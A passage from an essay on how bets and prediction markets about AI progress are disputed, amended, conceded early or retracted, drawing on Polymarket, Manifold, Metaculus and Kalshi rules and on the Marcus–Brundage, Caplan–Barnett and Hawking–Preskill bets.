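Such disputes are rare on Polymarket. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed results through November 2025, or about 1%. The rate ranged from 2.6% on one version of the system to 0.3% on the newest. In 253 cases, or 0.16% of all proposals, someone also disputed a replacement proposal. This is consistent with the 0.2% of contracts that Polymarket's spokeswoman says go to a UMA vote.

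Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found fewer, with 558 of 140,582 markets disputed, or 0.4%. They relied on the status labels in Polymarket's own data, whereas Nechepurenko read the blockchain records, which probably include more disputes. Some markets also had several disputes. The number has risen quickly since then. By May, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed in 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures in Mint.

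Bets on AI are probably disputed much more often than Polymarket questions. Most Polymarket questions, such as who won a football match, have an obvious answer by the time anyone proposes one, so they don't need a panel. Few require a judgment like whether a book is of Pulitzer caliber.

### Does wide discretion only postpone the argument?

Marcus and Brundage left "Oscar-caliber" undefined in 2024, so their judges will have to decide what it means after the deadline, with $22,000 and two reputations at stake. A critic could fairly say this postpones the argument. The suit market supports that criticism, because nobody defined a suit after the ruling in May, and traders had the same argument again in June.

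Even when a bet's wording is fixed, people can argue about it when something unexpected happens. Polymarket's market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship could pay out on only one player, but the event ended with two declared winners (*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025). In June 2026, a $345 million market got stuck on whether an interim agreement with Iran met the market's requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026).

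Another market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 coins in the last days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Some traders thought the date of the sale should count, while others thought the sale needed confirmation before the deadline. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the dispute went to a UMA vote. An AI bet could easily have this problem if a company built a winning model in December and announced it in January. The Marcus–Brundage panel could handle this because it has to decide what was feasible by the end of 2027 and can wait for late evidence.

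Wen and colleagues tested whether the wording of a market's rules predicts a dispute. They gave language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and the best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the models may be bad at spotting ambiguity, and the suit dispute came from one undefined word. Still, the result suggests that careful drafting can't prevent most disputes.

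The best model also agreed with UMA's rulings in about 90% of 259 settled disputes. A model would be cheap and always available as a judge. But UMA's rulings may be wrong, and AI sceptics might object to letting an AI company's product decide whether AI had succeeded.

Bettors who leave the meaning of a hard term to later discretion can still agree at the start on who will decide it. Agreement is easiest then because neither side knows which judge would help them. Marcus and Brundage have already lost part of this advantage and will lose more as 2027 goes on. They could still name three judges now, give the Long Now Foundation or someone else the power to replace them, and have them grade one AI-written novel and one screenplay before the results matter.

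## Changing the terms after the bet is made

Marcus and Brundage have been slower to name their judges than to revise their tasks. Since December 2024, the page where they published their bet has gained a standard for the obituaries and a scoring rule for the mathematical proofs. Most bettors who reread their terms halfway through will find something to fix, but even a small fix can make one side more likely to win. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner decides where $22,000 goes. A rewording that raises one side's chance of winning by five percentage points shifts control of $1,100, on average, to that side.

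### Three kinds of change

A clarification narrows the terms to one of the readings that the original words already allowed. For example, Polymarket ran a market on what Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would say at a July press conference, and one option was "Step/Stepping Down". Traders couldn't tell whether the word "step" alone would count. According to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*, Polymarket announced that Powell had to say "step down" or "stepping down".

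An amendment changes what counts as winning. If Alexander and Vitor had decided in 2023 to require four correct prompts instead of three, everyone would have seen that the bet had become harder for Alexander to win.

A substitution takes the place of a test that nobody can run as written, as when robots replaced humans in Alexander's prompts. Some terms provide for substitutions in advance. Under Kalshi's *COMMODITIES* terms for bets on commodity prices, Kalshi picks another publisher if the original permanently stops publishing the price.

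An amendment is harder to spot when it is worded like a clarification. Suppose Polymarket had announced that Powell's words would count only if he was talking about his own job. That would have sounded like a clarification, but the market was only about which words he would say, so a remark about a colleague stepping down would have counted before the announcement and not after it. A change is an amendment, even if it is called a clarification, when the new words exclude an outcome that the old words plainly counted, or count one that the old words plainly excluded.

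Even a genuine clarification can decide a bet. If Powell had already said "step" and nothing more, choosing between the two readings would have meant choosing the winners. Clarifications therefore need the same safeguards as amendments, unless the terms leave them to a judge.

### When a change is legitimate

A fair change meets four conditions:

1. The counterparty agrees to it in writing.
2. The parties make it before either side knows whom it helps, or it hurts the side that proposes it.
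3. The old wording stays visible, and the new wording has a date.
4. The parties tell people who have bet on the outcome elsewhere.

Under contract law, too, one party ordinarily can't change a contract alone. Courts in many places won't enforce a bet, but the reason for the rule still applies, because each side staked money on the original wording. Putting the agreement in writing also protects both parties against misremembering the terms, as even Alexander did with his deadline.

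Between the two bettors, agreement is mostly enough to justify a change. If Brundage chose to make a task harder for himself in November 2027, nobody could complain on his behalf. But onlookers treat the result as evidence about who understood AI better, and they learn little if the terms changed once the results were in. A bettor may also agree to a change that costs them money because refusing in public can make them look like a bad sport. Both problems are smaller when neither side knows whom the change will help. Each side usually has some idea, so a proposer should ask whether they would make the same proposal from the other side of the bet.

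If the old wording disappears, only people who saved a copy can check what changed. Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* has an optional change log with the date, the user's name and a summary of the change. Two bettors could easily keep the same kind of log.

The last condition is for people like the Metaculus forecasters who predicted the winner of the Marcus–Brundage bet. The bettors don't need the forecasters' permission to change the terms, but the forecasters can't adjust their predictions for a change they haven't heard about.

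### Why silence is not consent

Anyone who wants to change the terms needs the other side to say they agree, so posting the change and waiting for objections isn't enough. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), Paul Felthouse offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew wanted to sell but didn't reply, and an auctioneer then sold the horse to someone else by mistake. The court held that the uncle had never owned the horse, because the nephew had never told him he accepted the offer.

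A silent bettor's wishes are usually much less clear than the nephew's. The bettor may not have seen the proposal, especially if it is in a footnote to a page they last read a year ago, or may think it too silly to answer. If silence counted as consent, both bettors would have to keep checking the page, and a dishonest one could post a change while the other was on holiday.

A bettor who wants to change the terms but can't reach the counterparty should try every address they have, publish the proposed change, and set a deadline for a reply. If no reply comes, the original wording stays in force. A judge can still choose between interpretations of that wording, but can't amend it unless the terms allow it.

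Manifold's moderators do something similar when the creator of a market disappears and the result is unclear. They try to contact the creator and may wait a couple of months. If that fails, three moderators can settle the market if they all agree that the evidence leans far enough towards one reading. Otherwise they cancel it. Two bettors could agree on a similar rule at the start, for example by letting the judge approve a substitute test if one of them hasn't replied within 60 days.

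### The Marcus–Brundage notes

The original terms required "engaging brief biographies and obituaries". A note in brackets, labeled "amendment for clarification", now requires the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. Fixing the length clarifies the terms, since "brief" could mean 150 words or 1,500. But the quality standard changes them in Marcus's favor, because it excludes engaging obituaries that the original terms would have accepted but that aren't good enough for the Times.

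The old wording is still there, but the note has no date and doesn't record who proposed the change or whether Brundage agreed to it. He co-signed the bet and may well have approved, but the page is on Marcus's newsletter. Without a date, readers can't tell whether the men made the change in January 2025, when its effect was hard to foresee, or after seeing how well newer models wrote obituaries. Marcus and Brundage could fix this by adding "agreed by both" and the date.

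The change to the proof task is larger. Originally, AI had to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into checkable form. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how this would work and discussed it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had framed the task and has written a book with Marcus. A footnote now describes the result as "softening/clarifying" the challenge. The AI now gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must convert the proofs in all 20. The papers may rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or results that a reader can trace back to such a library by reading at most "N [TBA]" more pages.

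Limiting the papers makes the task easier, but requiring 20 out of 20 may make it harder, depending on what "arbitrary" meant. If it meant any proof that anyone could pick, the AI would have failed the original test with a single mistake, so the new test is easier. If it meant a typical proof, the judges might have accepted a 90% success rate. An AI that succeeds on 90% of eligible papers has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right (0.9²⁰), assuming the results are independent. At 95% it has a 36% chance, and it needs a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance. The judges have "final discretion", so they could accept 19 out of 20, but that would make the requirement less strict than it appears.

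On balance the change probably helps Brundage, as the word "softening" suggests. If Marcus proposed it, nobody should suspect him of trying to win by it. But the footnote records only a discussion between Litt and Davis. Outside experts are a good source of fixes to the terms, but their agreement with each other doesn't commit either bettor.

The missing number is the worst problem. If N is 0, every result a paper cites must already be in a library. If N is 500, the AI may have to work through several hundred pages of other people's mathematics before it can finish one proof. A large N therefore favours Marcus. The word "existing" is a similar problem, because the libraries keep growing. A paper 300 pages away from the nearest library in 2025 might be only 20 pages away by the end of 2027.

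Until Marcus and Brundage set N, they have only agreed to amend the task later, when each will have a better idea of which number suits them. They should choose N now, along with the date of the library version that counts. If they can't agree, the panel could choose N, provided it does so before looking at any AI's results.

### Two edits to a market on AI proofs

The mathematician Floris van Doorn runs the Manifold market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which has a separate yes-or-no question for each year. The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list as it stood on 1 August 2025. A comment under the market lists all 129, so later edits to Wikipedia can't change what traders bet on. In March 2026, van Doorn added two rules to the market's description, each marked "(Edit Mar 2026)".

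One edit covers conjectures with several parts or versions. The list has entries such as "Kaplansky conjectures" and "Hopf conjectures", and a trader could have argued that proving one conjecture in a group was enough. Now the AI must prove every part, or the strongest version. The edit clarifies the rules by choosing the stricter of two possible readings, but it hurt people who had bet on yes under the looser one. It also complicates an older ambiguity. The title uses the word "solve" while the rules require a "proof", so it's unclear whether a counterexample counts. If it does, traders could still disagree about an AI that disproved only the strongest version and left the weaker ones open.

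The other edit concerns credit. From the start, a collaboration between humans and AI was unlikely to count unless the AI did more than 90% of the work. Suppose an AI proves a conjecture in June, using a method that a mathematician posted in April. Under the old rules, traders could argue about whether she had contributed. Under the new rule, van Doorn may treat the proof as a collaboration because her post is less than three months old. If she had posted the method in February, citing it wouldn't count as a collaboration. The old wording had no three-month limit, so this is an amendment. It doesn't clearly favour either side, since the protection for older work helps traders who bet yes and the discretion over recent work helps those who bet no.

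Van Doorn couldn't realistically get every trader's written consent. But he had promised not to bet on the market, so he had no position of his own to favor, and he left a dated record of both changes. Traders who disliked the new rules could sell, although the price would already reflect those rules. With many traders and a neutral creator, this is close to the best anyone can do. Announcing the edits in a comment would also reach people who bought earlier and never reread the description.

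### What the platforms allow

Platforms can reword questions without asking each trader and not break the contract-law rule, because traders accept such changes when they join. In its rulebook, Kalshi (2025) defines a contract's specifications to include any changes the company makes later. Two private bettors have no such agreement unless they write one.

Metaculus is the most reluctant to reword questions. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe changing a question after it opens as "highly discouraged", and any change normally gets a note in the question and in the comments. Staff mainly consider what is fair to people who have already forecast. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when a question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. In many other cases, staff annul the question or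 rule it ambiguous, and nobody gets a score. If a data source disappears, staff try to find an equivalent, unless the question forbids it.

Metaculus also asks for stronger evidence from people who first complain about unclear wording after a question has closed. This gives forecasters a reason to speak up before they know which reading would help them, and two bettors could adopt the same rule.

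Manifold gives a question's creator more freedom. Under its *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that are vague or that events have made unworkable, and they shouldn't exploit loopholes in their own markets. Mowshowitz sets himself stricter rules in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*. He promises to fix an ambiguity as soon as someone points it out, but if he bets on one of his own markets before it is time to settle it, he locks the wording and hands any serious dispute to a neutral third party. Both sides of a two-person bet have a stake in it, so by this standard neither should edit the terms alone.

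Under *How are markets clarified*, Polymarket can issue "Additional context" updates in rare cases, when something unforeseen happens after trading has begun. According to the unofficial Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, the company may issue one even after traders have disputed a result, and UMA's voters usually follow it. Some updates narrow a term in a way most traders didn't expect, and others adjust the rules.

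The guide also describes clarifications that Polymarket worded to keep people trading. In July 2025 a congressional committee subpoenaed Ghislaine Maxwell, a convicted associate of Jeffrey Epstein, for an interview in prison. Traders disagreed about whether that would count as testifying before Congress, and the price was around 50 cents on the dollar. According to the guide, Polymarket deliberately left the answer unclear so that the market could stay open. Polymarket wants busy markets, so it is not neutral when it clarifies their terms. To its credit, it has started to announce when it may issue a clarification and to cancel all outstanding offers then, which stops fast traders from accepting offers made under the old wording.

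Kalshi can change a contract's data source and specifications after trading starts if the source becomes unreliable. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Notification*, sent to its regulator in 2022, describes a safer change. Kalshi reworded a contract about storm strength when nobody held the old version, so no trader could lose from the change.

In early 2026 Kalshi halted a market on Iran in which people had traded about $21.7 million. It settled the market at the last price before a death, relying on an exception in that market's own rules. The settlement was disputed, and DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi then moved to write the exception into its general rulebook. This gives future traders clearer notice but doesn't show what the earlier traders had understood.

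### When the losing side refuses

One objection to a consent rule is that the losing side can use it to block a sensible change to the terms. Suppose an optimist bets that an AI will pass a certain private exam by the end of 2027. In October of that year, the company that runs the exam goes bankrupt, when the best model is one question short of passing. The optimist proposes a similar exam. The sceptic refuses, and in January claims to have won because no AI passed.

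The sceptic can insist on the original terms, but if nobody can give the exam, a judge should decide what those terms mean. The judge can void the bet or, if the terms allow it, choose a replacement exam. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter made the question more precise and settled the dispute.

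A ruling should be tried before voiding the bet, because voiding rewards whoever is behind. A sceptic who expects to lose could refuse every replacement in the hope of getting the stake back. Voiding can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When Manifold cancels a market, traders get their stakes back, but those who had already sold at a profit lose that profit. Even so, one user in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* defends cancelling when someone has changed the criteria after people bet and every possible result would be unfair to some of them.

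Two bettors can also end a broken bet by having one pay the other the average gain the other can still expect from it. If Marcus and Brundage agreed that Brundage had a 95% chance of winning, Marcus would owe $900 (0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 20,000). But agreeing on that probability might be no easier than agreeing on a repair.

When the old test still works but gives a result that one side finds silly, the other side is entitled to refuse a change. It is then best to settle the old bet as written and make a new one. The physicists Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1991) ended up doing this with a bet about naked singularities, at odds of £100 to £50. A singularity is a point where gravity becomes so extreme that the known laws of physics break down. It is usually hidden inside a black hole, but a naked singularity would be visible from outside. Stephen Hawking bet that ordinary matter obeying Einstein's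 equations could "never" produce one.

Matthew Choptuik, another physicist, then used a supercomputer to find that such a singularity could form under very special conditions. He compared this to standing a pencil on its sharpened tip (Browne, 1997, *A Bet on a Cosmic Scale, And a Concession, Sort Of*). John Preskill admitted that the singularity could basically exist only in a computer, but he told Caltech that the laws of physics would allow it, "and that's what the bet was all about" (Tindol, *Stephen Hawking Makes Good On a Bet*).

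Hawking could have asked to add the word "generic", which would exclude singularities that disappear if the starting conditions change slightly. This would have been an amendment that saved him from losing, because "never" plainly covers special cases. He might have called it a clarification, since he probably wasn't thinking about such cases in 1991. Instead of asking for the change, he conceded "on a technicality" on 5 February 1997. Preskill, in *Black Hole Bets*, records that the three made a new bet the same day, on whether naked singularities can form under generic conditions.

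In the new terms, Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1997) note that Hawking had lost the first bet "by not demanding genericity". They define generic conditions as an open set of initial data, so any starting point close enough to the original must also produce a naked singularity. They also define "naked singularity", which the old terms had left undefined. Roughly, a naked singularity requires a light ray that reaches a distant observer and, when traced backwards, ends abruptly.

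Hawking lost the first bet because of a missing word, and he paid Preskill and Thorne what he owed. This was easy with £100 and some clothing at stake. Someone who owes $100,000 because of a missing word may be less gracious, and the winner may not want to bet again. The first bet required the loser to provide clothing with a "suitable concessionary message", and Hawking had T-shirts printed with "Nature Abhors a Naked Singularity". The new terms require a "truly concessionary" message.

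## Claiming victory or conceding before the deadline

Hawking conceded in 1997 because a calculation had already satisfied the wording of his bet. People who bet on AI often try to settle much sooner, when a new model does something startling years before the deadline. Scott Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, more than two and a half years early, and had to withdraw the claim. Conceding early is safer than claiming early, because someone who concedes by mistake mostly loses their own money.

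### Why early claims are often wrong

Someone who claims victory early chooses when to test and which result to show. Suppose an optimist checks the latest AI against the terms six times before the deadline. Each check has a 10% chance of a false pass, in which the AI isn't good enough but seems to succeed because of luck, lenient marking or a misread clause. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, compared with 10% for a single test on an agreed date.

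Readers who see only the announcement can't tell how many checks came before it. Say a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has reached the standard. The reader also thinks that an AI that has reached it always passes, and that one that hasn't passes 10% of the time. After one pass in a scheduled test, the reader should raise the 20% to 71% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)). If the optimist could have picked the pass from six checks, the reader should raise it only to 35%.

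Real checks aren't independent. An optimist who misreads a clause will probably misread it every time, which makes six checks about as risky as one. Repeating the test with fresh material guards against lucky passes. If the optimist requires two passes in a row, the risk falls to 1% per check and about 6% over six checks. Repetition doesn't correct a misread clause, so someone else has to check the optimist's reading.

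### How to claim an early win

A by-deadline bet allows one side to win early, so there is nothing improper about claiming early. There is also no hurry, since a genuine win doesn't expire. A careful claimant would do the following:

1. Save the evidence, including the exact model and settings, the prompts, every output, the dates and the number of earlier checks. Companies withdraw models, so nobody may be able to repeat the test later.
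2. Write to the counterparty before telling the public. The counterparty has the best reason to look for a mistake, and may find it easier to concede in an email than in front of an audience.
3. Go through every clause and write down the evidence that meets it.
4. Ask the judge to rule if the counterparty disagrees or doesn't reply.
5. Write "I claim to have won" until the counterparty or the judge agrees.

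The third step can be humbling even when no money is at stake. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored ten of her own predictions in August and found that one she had considered clearly met was more ambiguous.

The side betting against an event can use the same procedure once the event is impossible. Marcus Abramovitch argued that the AI crash had become impossible. Arguing that it had become very unlikely wouldn't have been enough.

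In a test-date bet, an early success is only a reason to propose settling early. If Alexander had put his chance of winning in June 2025 at 90%, he could have offered in 2022 to settle for $80 from Vitor, his expected gain from waiting (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100). Vitor could fairly have refused.

### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies fall short of what was promised, and he expected AI to do the same. Matthew Barnett, then studying AI trends at Epoch AI, challenged him to a bet.

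Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, or another economist they both accept, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. The bet is off if this happens to more than four exams.

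Barnett paid his $500 in advance. The terms say that Caplan "owes Matthew $500" if the AI succeeds, but they don't mention the prepayment. A payment of $500 would only return Barnett's stake, so Caplan would presumably owe $1,000.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and both men tried it on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded its answers himself and gave it 66, where an A started at 60. He had tried to copy Caplan's "nitpicky" style but warned that he wasn't an economics professor. He didn't claim to have won. Because the A was narrow, he wasn't sure that current AI could win the bet, but he felt good about having nearly six years left.

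Caplan graded a separate set of GPT-4's answers that a reader had produced for him, and gave it 73. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he had expected a C that year and a B within three years. The two sets of answers also show how much a single attempt depends on luck. One true-or-false question asked whether severe problems in credit markets should make a selfish person more willing to stay in education. GPT-4 answered "true" for Barnett and got full marks, but answered "false" for Caplan and got four out of ten.

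Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, although knowledgeable friends assured him it hadn't. So he tried a midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. It got the A even though Caplan was a strict grader who stood to lose money if AI kept getting A's. One reader complained that he had taken off points because GPT-4 didn't share his politics, in particular his view that a universal basic income is obviously misguided.

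None of this won the bet for Barnett, because the terms require six midterms and GPT-4 had taken only two. Caplan accepted what the results meant but wrote that he was "not conceding the bet", because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, it will get at least five A's out of six about 89% of the time (6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶), which leaves Caplan about an 11% chance, within the range he gave.

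He also mentioned that inflation was shrinking what he would have to repay, which may have been the better reason to wait. If he could earn 4% a year, he needed to set aside only about $800 in March 2023 to pay $1,000 in January 2029. Delay was therefore worth about $200 to him, more than the $100 to $150 that his chance of a lucky win was worth.

Caplan's page still showed no settlement in December 2025, and it seems nobody has run a six-exam test since. The terms don't say who can call for the test before the final date. Barnett had a reason to wait for better models in 2023, because a failed attempt could have lost him a bet he would win later. By early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan only a 7% chance of winning.

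### Barnett's concession

Barnett had been on the other side of an earlier bet. In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was badly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them.

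Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Later that year, a Google model did much better than before on MATH, a set of competition problems that made up one of the milestones. Barnett then downloaded the problems, which he had known mainly from other people's descriptions, and found that many were routine. He put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those figures, each bet was worth exactly nothing to him on average. By November he expected to lose, and he wrote a retrospective that found fault with nearly every milestone:

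| Milestone | Barnett's later view | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing alone gets 25%, so 80% needn't mean high competence | Unclear |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in a few years | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are simple | Met |
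| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS | Wrong programs could pass its checks | Unclear |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | Still a sound prediction | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives | Not met |

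He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that a win would be on a technicality and not very interesting. He messaged his opponents to ask how to pay them.

Barnett was right not to say that he had already lost. One reader argued that GPT-4 had probably met the MMLU milestone, and that OpenAI's new funding made the billion-dollar one almost certain. Barnett replied that GPT-4's 86.4% was an average over 57 subjects, while the terms required more than 80% on every subject. If GPT-4 had scored 50% on one subject, it would have needed to average only 87% on the other 56. He also noted that a company could buy a $2 billion supercomputer and train ten models on it, none of which cost $1 billion. If Tomás B. had claimed victory that week, the same checks would have stopped him.

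Barnett told readers he wasn't asking Besiroglu to concede too. Besiroglu waited until 23 December 2023, and both men paid. People who bet as partners should agree at the start whether one can concede for both. Otherwise a concession by one puts pressure on the other, even when nobody intends it to.

Nobody had to rule on the milestones when the first deadline arrived, because both men had settled long before. Looking back, one forum reader counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, but not the two physical ones, the robot and the car. That may be generous for MMLU and APPS, since the terms require a public document with the right kind of score. But two milestones were enough to lose the bet, and MATH and the olympiad are the safest two to count as met.

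Even the olympiad milestone was open to a quibble. The bettors had borrowed Christiano's criteria, and in 2025 Manifold traders argued over how strictly to read his requirement that the AI exist before the contest. There is much less doubt about the ability itself. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model got gold at the last olympiad.

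A concession settles the debt but doesn't make the proposition true. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* stayed open after both men had paid, because its outcome depended on the bet's milestones. In early 2025 traders still gave them an 8% chance of having been right. Matthew Barnett had commented there that he would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers ceasing to publish results on the benchmarks he had picked.

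### Expecting to lose

Litt has his own bet with Besiroglu. In March 2025, by which time Besiroglu had co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, Litt bet him that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so the bet was worth making only if he was at least 75% sure he would win. In February 2026 he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

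Litt thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed. His essay followed First Proof, a test in which mathematicians posed ten problems from their own unpublished work. The problems were lemmas, smaller steps towards a theorem. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models from OpenAI and Google together solved perhaps eight of them, at least partially. The models also produced what Litt called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The results are good evidence of fast progress, but writing a whole paper of the highest quality is much harder.

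Litt is also the judge of his bet with Besiroglu. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes the bet as being about whether AI can produce number theory papers that meet the standard of the journal *Annals of Mathematics*, with a limit of $100,000 in computing per paper. Litt wrote there that he would lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases, which removes most of the worry about a bettor judging his own bet. He also said that the AI would need to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, though a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis before 2030 should be enough by itself. Besiroglu could therefore claim victory early after a spectacular enough proof, but Litt has nothing to claim early because he bet against AI succeeding.

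A bettor who means to concede should say "I concede" and name the bet and the amount, because "I expect to lose" can also be true of a good bet. Barnett thought from the beginning that he would probably lose the 2030 bet to Helm-Burger, but he liked the odds. With a 40% chance of winning $1,500 and a 60% chance of losing $500, he and Besiroglu would gain $300 on average. One trader on the olympiad market worried that Christiano or Yudkowsky would say the prediction had come true in spirit but not by the letter, leaving everyone else to argue about what that meant.

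After the deadline, the loser should concede without waiting for a reminder. In 2011 the economist David Henderson bet Caplan $100 that university attendance would fall. Henderson would win if the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 enrolled at four-year institutions, which was 29.6% in 2009, was below 26.7% in 2019. It was 30.4%. Caplan had misremembered the end date and thought they had another year to wait, so Henderson (2022) told him that he had won. Henderson said that 2021 figures might have given him a chance, because universities had closed during the pandemic, but that neither of them had been betting on that.

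The investor Balaji Srinivasan conceded early, when he had almost no chance of winning. In March 2023 he bet $1 million that one bitcoin would be worth $1 million within 90 days. His opponent, who posts as James Medlock, had offered to bet against hyperinflation in the United States. In early May, with bitcoin below $30,000 and about six weeks to go, Srinivasan paid out $1.5 million, split equally between Medlock, the charity GiveDirectly and Bitcoin developers. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", which Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reproduces, asks losers to pay promptly and never to protest that they were "really right". Srinivasan paid early and paid more than he owed, but he presented the payment as a warning that a financial crisis was still coming.

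### Whether to concede early

Suppose a bettor has a probability *p* of winning *b* and otherwise loses *a*. Conceding early costs *a* for certain, while waiting costs (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb* on average. Conceding therefore costs *p*(*a* + *b*) more than waiting, on average.

When Barnett put his chances of winning at 50% and 25% in 2022, conceding both bets would have cost him and Besiroglu a combined $1,000 in expected value. If his chance had fallen to 5% on each bet by March 2023, conceding would have cost them only $150. In exchange, he ended two bets that could have run for years and produced new quarrels. Someone who wanted to take the 2030 bet had asked for it to be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down, and a reader then asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before releasing GPT-4 counted as a slowdown.

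The winner also gets the money sooner. One of Barnett's opponents promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

Early concession can mislead readers. One reader concluded from Barnett's concession that dangerous AI was coming between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett disagreed. He had moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, and much of what he had learned was that his milestones were too easy. His retrospective was more informative than the concession, and he could have published it without paying anyone. Caplan did much the same when he published GPT-4's grades and put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

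The best argument for waiting comes from another of Caplan's bets. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, and many people would have paid up then. That November, Caplan (2016) wrote that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before". Britain left on 31 January 2020, so he won by 30 days. Some readers thought he had won on a technicality. Another replied that losing because of one departure would have been the technicality, since the original dispute was about whether the union would collapse.

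A striking AI release can produce the same false certainty as the referendum. A bettor who has just watched a model do something they thought was years away can't easily estimate their remaining chances, and would lose little by waiting a month. Barnett conceded two days after GPT-4's release, but this was less hasty than it looks because he had been expecting to lose since November.

A bettor who expects to lose should publish their new estimate straight away, since readers can use it whether or not any money changes hands. They should pay early only if their remaining chance is small and they wouldn't feel they deserved the win. Otherwise they are entitled to the test they agreed to, and the counterparty shouldn't treat their honesty about the odds as a concession, because bettors will stop being candid if they are punished for it.

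The two sides can also make a concession reversible. One of Barnett's opponents accepted his early payment but wanted to be able to return it if AI progressed more slowly than they feared. With such a refund, the loser risks only the interest and the winner can use the money in the meantime, but somebody has to keep checking the original terms. In this case the checking could stop in July 2025, when the olympiad became the second milestone and Barnett lost both bets as written.

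## Retracting a premature claim

A bettor who announces a win too early has misinformed the readers and may be holding the counterparty's money. Suppose Ann bets Ben $500 at even odds that an AI will answer ten fixed prompts correctly by the end of 2027. On 2 March 2027 she announces on her blog that one has, and Ben pays. A week later she notices that she had reworded two of the prompts. Her retraction can be short:

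> Correction, 9 March 2027: On 2 March I wrote that I had won my bet with Ben. I withdraw that claim. I had reworded two of the prompts, which the terms don't allow. I have returned his $500. The bet remains open until 31 December 2027.

Ann should put this at the top of the original post and leave the rest of the post as it was. She should also repeat it just as prominently wherever she announced the win. If she emailed the news to 5,000 subscribers, a comment under the post isn't enough. Readers can use her reason to judge what else to doubt. Reworded prompts cast doubt on her other tests, but a disagreement over one unclear answer wouldn't.

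Scott Alexander's October 2022 retraction did most of this, but he didn't put it where he had made the claim. In December 2025 the original post at Astral Codex Ten still had no correction at the top, so anyone who followed an old link found only the claim of victory. Two and a half years into the bet, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* recalled a premature declaration of victory but expressed uncertainty about whether anyone had settled the bet.

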